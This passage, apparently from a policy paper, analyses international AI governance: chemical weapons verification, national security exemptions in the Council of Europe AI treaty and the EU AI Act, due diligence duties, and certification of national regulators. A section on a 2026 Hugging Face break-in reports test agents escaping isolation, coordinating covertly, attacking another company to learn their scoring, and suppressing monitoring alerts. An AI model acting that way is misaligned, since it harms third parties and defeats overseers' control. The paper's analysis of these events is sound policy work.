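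Two states that destroy all their chemical weapons both end up with none, whereas a cap on AI would leave the leading state and the one behind it unequal.

### What the convention refutes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, great powers accepted intrusive checks on themselves and have since undergone thousands of routine inspections. OPCW inspectors watched the US Army destroy its stockpile for years, so an American official would be wrong to say that no sovereign country would let foreigners inspect its military sites. The third part of the asymmetry claim, that development limits are much harder to win because they need more intrusive checks, is therefore too simple. States accepted intrusive checks when the weapon had lost most of its value and they could hide unrelated secrets from inspectors.

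Neither condition holds for frontier AI today. The stakes were also much lower when the United States insisted on its veto. If it would not fully open its sites to protect a ban on weapons it was destroying, it is unlikely to do so for the technology it most wants to lead. The case is consistent with that part of the asymmetry claim, but only as a claim about AI today, not about every limit on states.

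The convention also complicates the comparison with misuse rules because it includes such a rule. Members must pass laws that forbid their own people to make or use chemical weapons. In 2025 the OPCW found that only 14 of 24 states in a UN conference on the Middle East had comprehensive laws to carry out the convention. Five had partial laws and five had none, including two that were not members. By then, all the world's declared stockpiles had been destroyed. This shows that states can carry out the limit on themselves while the supposedly easy rule on private people remains unfinished. It doesn't show that disarming is easier than legislating, because most of those 24 states never had a stockpile to destroy.

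Routine inspections are a better model for limits on AI than challenge inspections. A routine visit involves no accusation, requires no secret intelligence and gives the host little excuse to retaliate. It would not find a hidden data centre, but governments could leave that search to their intelligence services. The treaty could keep the right to a challenge inspection for emergencies, provided that nobody's safety depended on a government being willing to use it.

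## National security exemptions in AI treaties and laws

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the AI treaties and laws adopted since 2024 mostly leave out armies. They do so through national security exemptions, which are clauses that exclude military, defence or intelligence activity. These exemptions seem to support the asymmetry claim, because governments appear to be regulating everybody's AI except their own, but in one negotiation the United States wanted the rules to cover security agencies and leave out most companies.

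### What the Council of Europe treaty covers

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, and it requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 of the text that the Council of Europe (2024) published treats different activities differently:

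| Activity | Treatment under Article 3 |
|---|---|
| AI of public authorities and of companies acting for them | States must apply the treaty |
| AI of other private actors | States must address the risks but choose how |
| Protecting national security interests | States need not apply the treaty |
| Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" | Outside the treaty, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
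| National defence | Outside the treaty |

A state may choose to apply the treaty to its national security work but not to defence, which is outside the treaty's scope. A state that uses the security exemption is still supposed to respect international human rights law and its own democratic institutions.

The security exemption depends on an activity's purpose, whoever carries it out. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), if a system has several uses, the treaty still covers those unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption". That is a little strong, but Article 3 doesn't define national security or appoint anyone to decide whether a government has invoked the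 exemption honestly.

Each government that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main chapters to companies that do not work for the state or take "other appropriate measures". These measures may be voluntary, according to the treaty's explanatory report, and a government can change its declaration at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, shows that Norway chose to apply the chapters and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act.

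By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty is not yet binding because it needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member.

### How the security exemption entered the treaty

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) excluded only AI used for national defence. It applied to public and private actors, and it let states restrict some procedural rights for security reasons when this was necessary and proportionate. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan, an observer in the talks, asked how "national defense" differed from the broader "national security". It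 also doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian systems at the design stage, since AI generally has both uses.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still excluded only defence from its scope. In July, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) removed that exclusion. States could make exceptions to the treaty's principles only where their existing law allowed them. By December, the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had restored the defence exclusion and contained four rival clauses on national security.

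The final clause is looser than three of those four, which exempted security work only if the state did it in line with international law. The final text exempts it "with the understanding that" the state will do so. A state that broke human rights law could therefore argue that it had not lost the exemption. The same three clauses also referred to "essential" security interests, and the final text drops that word.

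European governments did the most to bring in the exemption. In October 2022 the Czech government, which was chairing the EU's internal talks, offered the other member states two negotiating positions (Council of the European Union, *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations*, 2022). The first left national security within the treaty but described it as each member state's sole responsibility. The second aimed to exclude national security, to match the AI Act that the EU was then negotiating. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) drew on interviews about the negotiations and found that the European Commission, which represented the EU, never got a mandate to include national security.

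US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security so that countries that disrespect human rights, such as China, could not join without accepting rules for their security services. They also argued that democracies should not exempt themselves from a treaty meant to set a global standard. The United States gave way when the Europeans would not change their position. Civil society groups also objected to the exemption, and Hoxtell credits them with the reference to international human rights law in the final clause.

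The two sides reversed their positions on whether the treaty should cover companies. EU officials wanted companies covered unless a state opted out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept binding rules only for governments and companies working for them, and it largely got its way. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors.

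The United States, the leading AI power, was therefore more willing to bind its security agencies than its companies, which is evidence against the view that states always exempt themselves. One reason is that the Biden administration could direct federal agencies by executive order, but Congress had not passed a law that would let it regulate AI companies in general. The rules would also have required the agencies to reveal little, because the treaty relies on states' own reports and has no international inspectors. It is not known whether the Senate would have agreed to the treaty.

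There is also little evidence about these positions. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the drafting sessions were confidential and that the public records of the full meetings do not show what each state wanted. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public.

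The European position was partly about the division of power between the EU and its member states. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. A government that let the EU negotiate rules for its intelligence service would have been giving up some of that authority, regardless of what China or Russia gained from the AI treaty. This loss of sovereignty is a real concern, but it has little to do with fear of a rival.

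### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). As in the treaty, the exemption applies to companies as well as governments. It also covers systems that are not sold or operated in the EU, if their output is used there only for those purposes. For example, it would cover an American system that sends target lists to a European army.

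This exemption also grew during the negotiations. Hoxtell reports that the Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded military purposes but did not mention national security. Slovenia, which chaired the governments' talks later that year, proposed new wording. ECNL (2022), a European group that defends civil society organisations, complained that the justification for this wording left it unclear whether the exemption would cover companies that developed military systems on their own initiative, or military activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping.

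In November 2022 the governments agreed to exempt military, defence and national security uses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that they did so because several member states wanted it. According to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, negotiators settled the final clause in the last stage of their talks with the European Parliament. France seems to have been especially active. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* uses more than 100 internal documents to show how France obtained amendments that gave police and border officials more freedom to use AI surveillance.

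artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a passage of the Act that explains the exemption, gives two reasons for it. National security belongs to the member states, and public international law is a better framework for military AI. Critics were not persuaded. In August 2023 ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), written with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warned that excluding these systems from both the Act and the treaty would leave a "huge regulatory gap". AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, made a similar complaint about both texts.

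Courts may narrow the exemption. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that EU governments must already meet conditions when they cite national security to justify keeping people's data. Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary policing and remains within the Act.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Council of the European Union (2025) considered postponing them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from the compliance company Modulos, now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the listed uses.

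### The UN's civilian and military tracks

The UN General Assembly limits its general resolutions on AI to the "non-military domain". The United States sponsored the first, resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted in March 2024. China sponsored another in July, on helping poorer countries develop AI, with the same limit. The two leading AI powers apparently did not disagree about excluding military AI.

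In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Even with military AI excluded, the United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

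The UN resolutions' exclusion of military AI is narrower than the European national security exemptions because it does not cover civilian intelligence agencies. It also spares armies very little, since the resolutions are not binding. The UN's division of labour therefore probably explains the exclusion better than fear of legal duties does. The General Assembly handles weapons in a separate disarmament committee, which has also taken up military AI.

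That committee's work led to resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It sets no caps or bans and provides for no inspections.

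Governments have also made voluntary commitments outside the UN. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed. A series of summits has produced further statements. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul statement in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

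The laws of war bind armies whatever technology they use, but governments have mostly chosen unenforceable commitments in their new agreements on military AI. This fits Abbott and Snidal's expectation that states prefer soft law when national security is involved. These commitments also show that governments can exempt military AI from one text and still discuss it elsewhere.

### What the exemptions prove

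Governments have exempted their militaries from AI rules in three settings, and in Europe they have also exempted intelligence work. This supports the view that states exempt themselves, and they will probably demand the same exemptions in any new AI treaty.

The European exemptions are weaker evidence that states accept AI rules against terrorists more readily than limits on their own AI development, because they free security services both from rules about how to build AI and from rules against abusing it, for instance to spy on protesters. A misuse rule modelled on Resolution 1540 would not need such an exemption, because it would not cover a state's own agents.

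Similar clauses are also common in treaties unrelated to AI. The Council of Europe's drafters took their wording on defence from the organisation's 1949 founding statute. The 1944 convention on civil aviation does not apply to military aircraft, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts warships from its pollution rules, and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention does not cover the official duties of armies. Exempting military aircraft from the aviation convention did not stop governments from agreeing to limit combat aircraft in Europe in a 1990 arms control treaty.

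Treaties that regulate an industry usually exempt the military, which arms control treaties can't do because their purpose is to limit military forces. A limit on AI development could be written as either kind of treaty. Governments would probably include a military exemption out of habit if they wrote it as industrial regulation. If they wrote it as arms control, they would have to argue openly about military projects and would face the obstacles that have stopped many arms control agreements.

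The European treaty protects human rights and the AI Act deals mostly with product safety, so loss of control was not the main concern of either. A minister who does not want judges to review wiretaps might still accept limits on a military model that could escape its operators' control. The justification in recital 24 is also weaker for loss of control, because the laws of war regulate attacks in some detail but cover very little of how an army should train and test a model in peacetime.

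The treaty's research exemption may be better evidence than its security exemption that states accept AI rules against terrorists more readily than limits on their own development. The research exemption covers systems "not yet made available for use", which usually includes frontier models in training, and a development limit would restrict that training. Hoxtell found that officials widely resisted binding rules on research because they feared stifling innovation. They resisted rules even on civilian research, in a negotiation among mostly friendly countries, so military secrecy and fear of a rival cannot fully explain their resistance. However, the officials were rejecting human rights assessments at the design stage, and they might have responded differently if shown a serious risk of catastrophe.

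The research exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights. That would surely include a test from which a dangerous model escaped, but the developer or the government would have to recognise the danger beforehand.

### One model with two customers

Suppose a German company sells an AI model to the public and also supplies it to Germany's defence ministry. The table shows which rules apply to each use, assuming the Council of Europe treaty has taken effect for Germany and the AI Act's postponed duties have started.

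| Use | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital decides which emergency patients to treat first | Applies | Applies |
| The defence ministry plans an attack | Does not apply to this use | Does not apply |
| An intelligence service searches intercepted messages | Does not apply to this use | Germany may choose not to apply it |
| The police borrow the ministry's version to investigate burglaries | Applies | Applies |
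| The company tests an unreleased successor in its laboratory | Mostly does not apply yet | Does not apply unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| The company builds a separate system that only the ministry will use for defence | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Under recital 24 of the EU AI Act, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act, so the company selling it must meet the Act's requirements, including any duties on developers of general-purpose models. A defence ministry can still use the product for defence without following the Act. If the police take over the ministry's version, they become responsible for making sure their use complies.

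The ministry benefits from the rules on the public product because it receives a model the company has already tested and documented. But it may then retrain the model on military data and remove the safeguards. Neither the Act nor the treaty would require anyone to test the result for defence use. Resolution 79/239 would encourage Germany to use the model responsibly, and the laws of war would apply to any attack officers planned with it.

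The separate military system is the most worrying case for loss of control. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models probably don't apply to the model inside it. The exemption mentions only AI systems, which leaves room to argue that the duties still cover the model, but Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Companies currently sell most frontier models to the public, so the Act still covers those models when armies also buy them. A government could avoid the Act from the start by commissioning a frontier model only for its army. If a treaty capped training runs but copied this exemption, the United States and China would each have a reason to move their largest projects into their defence ministries, where other countries would find them hardest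 to check.

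## Limits on developers written as duties of states to regulate companies

Governments could word a limit on AI development as Resolution 1540 is worded, as a duty on states to police private actors. Each state would promise to license the developers on its territory, make them keep their systems under control and punish those that don't. If this were enough to prevent loss of control, a development limit would burden a state little more than a misuse rule, and the claim that states accept misuse rules more readily would be much weaker.

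### The duty to prevent harm abroad

International law arguably requires some of this regulation already. Under the due diligence duty, a state must take reasonable steps to stop private actors on its territory from harming other states. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes how the duty developed.

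In the Trail Smelter case, the United States complained that fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada were damaging land across the border. The arbitral tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in ways that cause significant injury in another state. Because Canada had agreed to the arbitration, the tribunal could also set rules for how the Canadian company ran its smelter, including limits on emissions.

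The Corfu Channel case of 1949 began when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states. UNIDIR reads the judgment as applying this duty only when the state knows about the danger and can do something reasonable about it. A danger on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew about it.

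Uruguay authorised pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina sued. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but did not find that it had failed to prevent pollution. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an article from the European Society of International Law, quotes the standard the court applied. A state must have suitable rules and exercise "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them on public and private operators. It may also have to assess a project's effects beforehand and consult the countries the project could harm.

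A country with a duty to regulate its frontier lab would need both a law against dangerous AI and a regulator that understands the lab's work and checks it. Someone would have to assess the riskiest training runs and tests before they began, and the government would have to warn other countries about serious dangers. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, set out similar duties for hazardous activities in 2001, including prior authorisation, which is much like a licence. But a state only has to do its best to prevent significant harm, so a careful government would not break the rule merely because a model escaped.

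The legal basis for a state's duty to regulate companies is weaker for AI than for pollution. Verfassungsblog points out that the International Court of Justice's climate change opinion treated due diligence as a standard for judging how well a state meets some other obligation. For pollution, that obligation is the duty to prevent environmental harm. AI has no firmly established equivalent, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm cover only harm through an activity's "physical consequences". That would include harm from an engineered pathogen but perhaps not from hacking a foreign computer.

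*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law requires states to protect people's lives from AI, both at the design stage and after humans have lost control of a system. It says this duty also covers threats to people in other countries. The argument draws on decisions by the European and Inter-American human rights courts, neither of which can rule against the United States or China.

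How much the duty requires also depends on what a government is supposed to know. For cyberattacks, UN experts have described a voluntary norm under which a state should act once it is aware of an attack from its territory, or another country has told it of one in good faith, but does not have to monitor everything. Under the rules on hazardous activities, a state should look for risks in advance. If the cyber norm applied to AI, Washington could wait for a complaint about a system, whereas under the hazardous-activity rules it would have to examine the system before anything went wrong, which comes close to a development limit.

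A government could not decide for itself that it had been careful enough. According to Columbia Law School's climate law blog, international judges want to assess due diligence objectively, using factors such as scientific knowledge, international standards and the risk of harm. But neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the court could hear a dispute between them about AI only if both agreed.

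Clarifying the law will probably take a long time. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate subject only in 2025. Its earlier work on harm from lawful but hazardous activities lasted from 1978 to 2006, according to a United Nations note. The last part of that work dealt with who should bear the losses. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers this question badly neglected for AI that causes harm across borders.

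### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a scheme that would give such a duty definite content. A new International AI Organization would certify states, instead of companies or projects, in three steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how states regulate AI.
2. Its auditors check whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
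3. Certified states refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export AI chips to them.

In one version of the standards, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training method to its regulator in advance. The developer or an outside assessor would then study the risks. Companies that train large models would need a separate licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

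Countries often hesitate to punish treaty violators because each would prefer another country to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to write the trade restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. Punishment would then follow by default, and a government would have to change its law to avoid it. However, if one large market left the scheme, others might follow.

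Certification protects secrets better than most development limits do. Each state's own regulator would examine its labs and act as a "firewall" between them and the international auditors, who would mostly examine the regulator. But the people writing the standards might still need to know secrets. They would have to know how efficient the best training methods are to keep a compute threshold up to date, and a company that had made training ten times more efficient would not want its rivals to find out. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining why it is needed, but a rival might well suspect that the standard had been chosen to help the state's own companies.

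States without enough expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Its checks would also be more credible than a state's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared self-inspection to a lift that only the building's owner has checked. But the United States and China would almost certainly keep their own regulators, so checks on the most capable models would be the least independent.

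### The comparison with aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well its 193 members oversee aviation safety and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same standards to judge foreign regulators. If it finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States, even safe ones. China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the United States therefore has a strong reason to let foreigners judge its regulator.

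Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' controls on money laundering and found that 36% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. Better aircraft must explain much of the fall in accidents, and Trager and colleagues admit that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. These figures are less useful as evidence than the fact that so many governments have let outsiders audit their regulators at all.

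AI lacks some features that help aviation audits work. Accidents can expose a weak aviation regulator, but a weak AI regulator might look competent until the first disaster. Trager and colleagues also accept that the great powers' interests differ more on AI than on aviation.

The trade penalty would be least effective against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Few governments could do without American or Chinese AI, and China has already accepted disadvantages for the sake of independence. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, recounts that when Washington allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025, Beijing told customs officers not to let them in. Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. This makes a threat to withhold American chips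 less persuasive, although it doesn't prove that Chinese developers can manage without them. An import ban would also hurt the American businesses that build products on Chinese open-weight models, and customs officers could not easily tell which model a program contained.

No government has set up the organisation. Trager and colleagues wanted a summit in 2023 to start a process that would settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain held the summit that November, but no such process followed.

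Later proposals have kept national licensing but added stronger powers. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) would have states coordinate licences for higher-risk AI, but would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop very high-risk systems. It would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Scholefield and colleagues would have an international network oversee audits of individual developers. Both proposals would reduce state sovereignty in some of the ways that certification was meant to avoid.

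### Laws that already cover loss of control

Domestic law has moved faster than diplomacy. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four such risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the code promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models for signs of danger, and hold back if the risk is too high. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

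For these companies, the rules on misuse and loss of control are part of the same procedure. The EU has not had to persuade the US or Chinese government to accept either set of rules, because the Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading its developer's control. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, and legislators softened the second one after the industry objected. New York's governor signed a similar law in December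 2025 that requires reports within 72 hours.

These laws show that governments will regulate their own companies, at least mildly, to prevent loss of control. None of them caps training or requires a licence to begin it. They mainly make companies plan, test and report, so they are poor evidence that a government would accept a limit that slowed its leading developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

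In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

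KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The damage was modest, but the agents had acted against their developer's intentions, and for several days nobody at OpenAI could have stopped them.

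The Hugging Face episode is an imperfect international case because the company has its headquarters in New York. An earlier episode crossed a border more clearly. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 times on a disused German software wiki, using it as a message board, according to Khalid. Probably neither episode caused the "significant" harm that international law requires.

If the agents had shut down a German hospital, Germany could have claimed that the United States had failed in its due diligence duty. American officials could have answered, citing the Corfu Channel case, that they had not known about the attack, since OpenAI itself had not noticed it. Germany would have replied that a careful government would have had a regulator watching such tests. This reply is stronger since July, because a government that hosts a frontier lab can no longer easily say that it did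 not foresee the risk.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a similar argument against OpenAI. He said the company's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody had died or been injured and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

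Bonta therefore sued in November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He is seeking court orders to change the company's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged conduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

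Other American states have complained about the danger to their own residents, much as the United States once complained about the Canadian smelter. The Iowa Attorney General's Office says a coalition of states believes OpenAI's failures put them at imminent risk of substantial harm. Alabama opened its own investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These states can pursue the company in American courts, but a foreign government would find that harder and would probably depend on Washington or California to act.

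The investigation also shows why a regulator needs legal powers. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than 1,000 full transcripts. But OpenAI had invited the team, set the period and questions it would examine, and could remove non-public information from the team's report. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also says that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when it made some judgement calls in drafting the report.

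A state regulator could demand access and would have less reason to worry about a company's goodwill. METR has said that thorough investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Even that access might not reveal everything. Boone reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI had found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts. A government that relied on the company's own monitoring could be honestly mistaken when it told other countries that its labs were under control.

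### Projects outside the rule

A duty to regulate companies does not cover projects a government runs itself. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A rule worded like Resolution 1540 would not apply to anyone acting under lawful authority. The due diligence duty is broader because it covers harm from a state's own activities as well as private ones.

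| Who builds the model | Rule worded like Resolution 1540 | Certification of states | Due diligence duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company without the required licence | The state must stop it | The state must stop it | The state must take reasonable steps |
| A company whose licence ignores a known danger | Unclear, as the licence may count as lawful authority | The state may lose its certificate | The state is probably in breach |
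| A company building a secret model on the army's orders | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | Applies in principle |
| An intelligence agency's own laboratory | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies in principle |

Resolution 1540's "lawful authority" wording would be a serious problem if applied to licensed companies. Terrorists do not operate under government permits, so in 2004 the drafters could safely treat lawful authority as a sign that an activity was not terrorism. AI companies would routinely hold permits, and a government that wanted a forbidden training run could license it and then say that the company was acting lawfully. Under the Trail Smelter decision, a license would be no excuse, because a state that permits the harm is as responsible as one that causes it. A treaty would have to include the same rule and define the forbidden activity itself, instead of leaving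 the definition to each state's law.

Trager and colleagues had good reasons to start with civilian AI. Companies were building most of the leading models in 2023, and arms control tends to be slow. They also expected armies to benefit from civilian safety rules, because military technology usually depends on civilian technology. But a strict rule on companies has the same weakness as a military exemption. If the United States nationalised a lab, the rule would no longer apply, though the same researchers could continue the same training run.

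Defence contracts already blur the boundary between governments and the AI companies they regulate. Khalid, in an article arguing for shared US-Chinese rules, writes that the White House told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused a contract clause permitting all lawful government uses. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a judge blocked the label in August. TechCrunch reported in June that the NSA was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working at the agency.

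Under a treaty of this kind, the US government would have to make Anthropic keep its models under control while also being a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on them. Other countries might reasonably doubt that the US regulator would be strict with a model the NSA needed.

International auditors deciding whether to certify a country could not easily settle the doubt. Governments often do not publish their rules on defence and national security, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out such rules for this reason.

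### Does this lower the sovereignty cost?

A state that polices its own companies does not have to show its models to a rival, and it keeps control of its own legislation. It would still have to let foreigners assess its regulator, but many governments already accept this for their aviation regulators.

How much freedom of action a state keeps under a duty to regulate companies depends on the standard it must enforce. Making companies test their models and report incidents restricts the state little, as European and Californian law shows, but stopping them from training above a cap would slow the United States about as much as a cap on the country itself.

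Relying on national regulators also makes cheating easier to hide, which can cancel the savings on inspection. In the worked example of a leader and a follower, the leader's satisfaction with a development limit was −1.5. If national regulators cut each side's inspection cost from 2 to 0.5, the leader's satisfaction rises to zero, making it indifferent to the limit. But if weaker checks also reduce the limit's protection from 6 to 4.5, the leader's satisfaction falls back to −1.5.

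Wording limits as duties to regulate companies therefore reduces the loss of sovereignty from rules on testing and reporting, but with a strict cap it mostly hides that loss until a government wants a model that its companies may not build. Treaty drafters could extend the duty to every frontier project on a state's territory, whoever owns it, and have the state's own security-cleared inspectors check the secret ones. But governments would then be promising to limit themselves, and each would have to trust its rival's assurances about the projects it feared most.

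## Whether misuse agreements lead to limits on states or replace them

If governments agree to rules against terrorists more readily than to limits on themselves, a rule against misuse of AI will probably come before any limit on development. People who want a development limit then have to decide whether to support the misuse rule. The stepping-stone hypothesis is that a misuse agreement makes a later development limit more likely, because governments can build on the agreement. The substitute hypothesis is that it makes a development limit less likely, because governments treat the misuse agreement as enough. A misuse agreement might also have no effect on whether governments later limit development.

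### How one agreement could affect the next

To keep dangerous models from criminals, two governments have to agree on which models are dangerous and how to test them. A limit on development needs some of the same definitions. A model that can break into a bank's network for a criminal might also be able to escape its developer's network, so a test of hacking ability would be useful for both kinds of agreement. But a test of whether a model helps with pathogens reveals little about whether it obeys its operators.

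A misuse agreement would also put officials in regular contact and give them tools they could reuse. If customs officers keep a register of chips to catch smugglers, inspectors could later use it to see where a state might train a forbidden model.

The agreement would probably help less with trust. If China helps the United States catch a gang that threatens both countries, American officials learn that China dislikes the gang and has competent police, but not whether it would keep a promise that went against its interests. They would learn more if China prosecuted hackers who had been useful to its intelligence service.

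On the other hand, an easy agreement could reduce the pressure for a harder one. Public fear of AI is likely to be strongest just after a disaster, when governments may briefly accept measures they would normally refuse. If the only draft agreement ready at that moment is about terrorists, they may sign it and tell voters that they have dealt with the danger.

A rule modelled on Resolution 1540 would also make it more respectable for states to have dangerous AI, because the rule would ban only non-state actors from having it. And it would take up the time of the few officials who understand both AI and arms control.

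Even if a misuse agreement does reduce the chance of a development limit, it may still be worth having. Suppose the misuse agreement is worth M, the limit is worth L, and signing the first lowers the probability of the second by d. The misuse agreement does more harm than good only if

d × L > M, or d > M/L

If a limit on states is worth ten times as much as a misuse agreement, the agreement does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of the limit by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who thinks the limit has only a 5% chance should therefore welcome the agreement, since it cannot lower that chance by more than five points. But if they thought the limit was worth a hundred times as much, they should worry about losing a single point. Two people who agree completely about the politics could therefore give opposite advice because they value the limit differently.

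The two hypotheses predict different things after governments sign a misuse agreement:

| What to look at | If it leads to limits | If it replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of later texts | They cover states' own laboratories and armies | They stay with criminals |
| Definitions | Officials reuse them for their own projects | They exclude whatever a state authorises |
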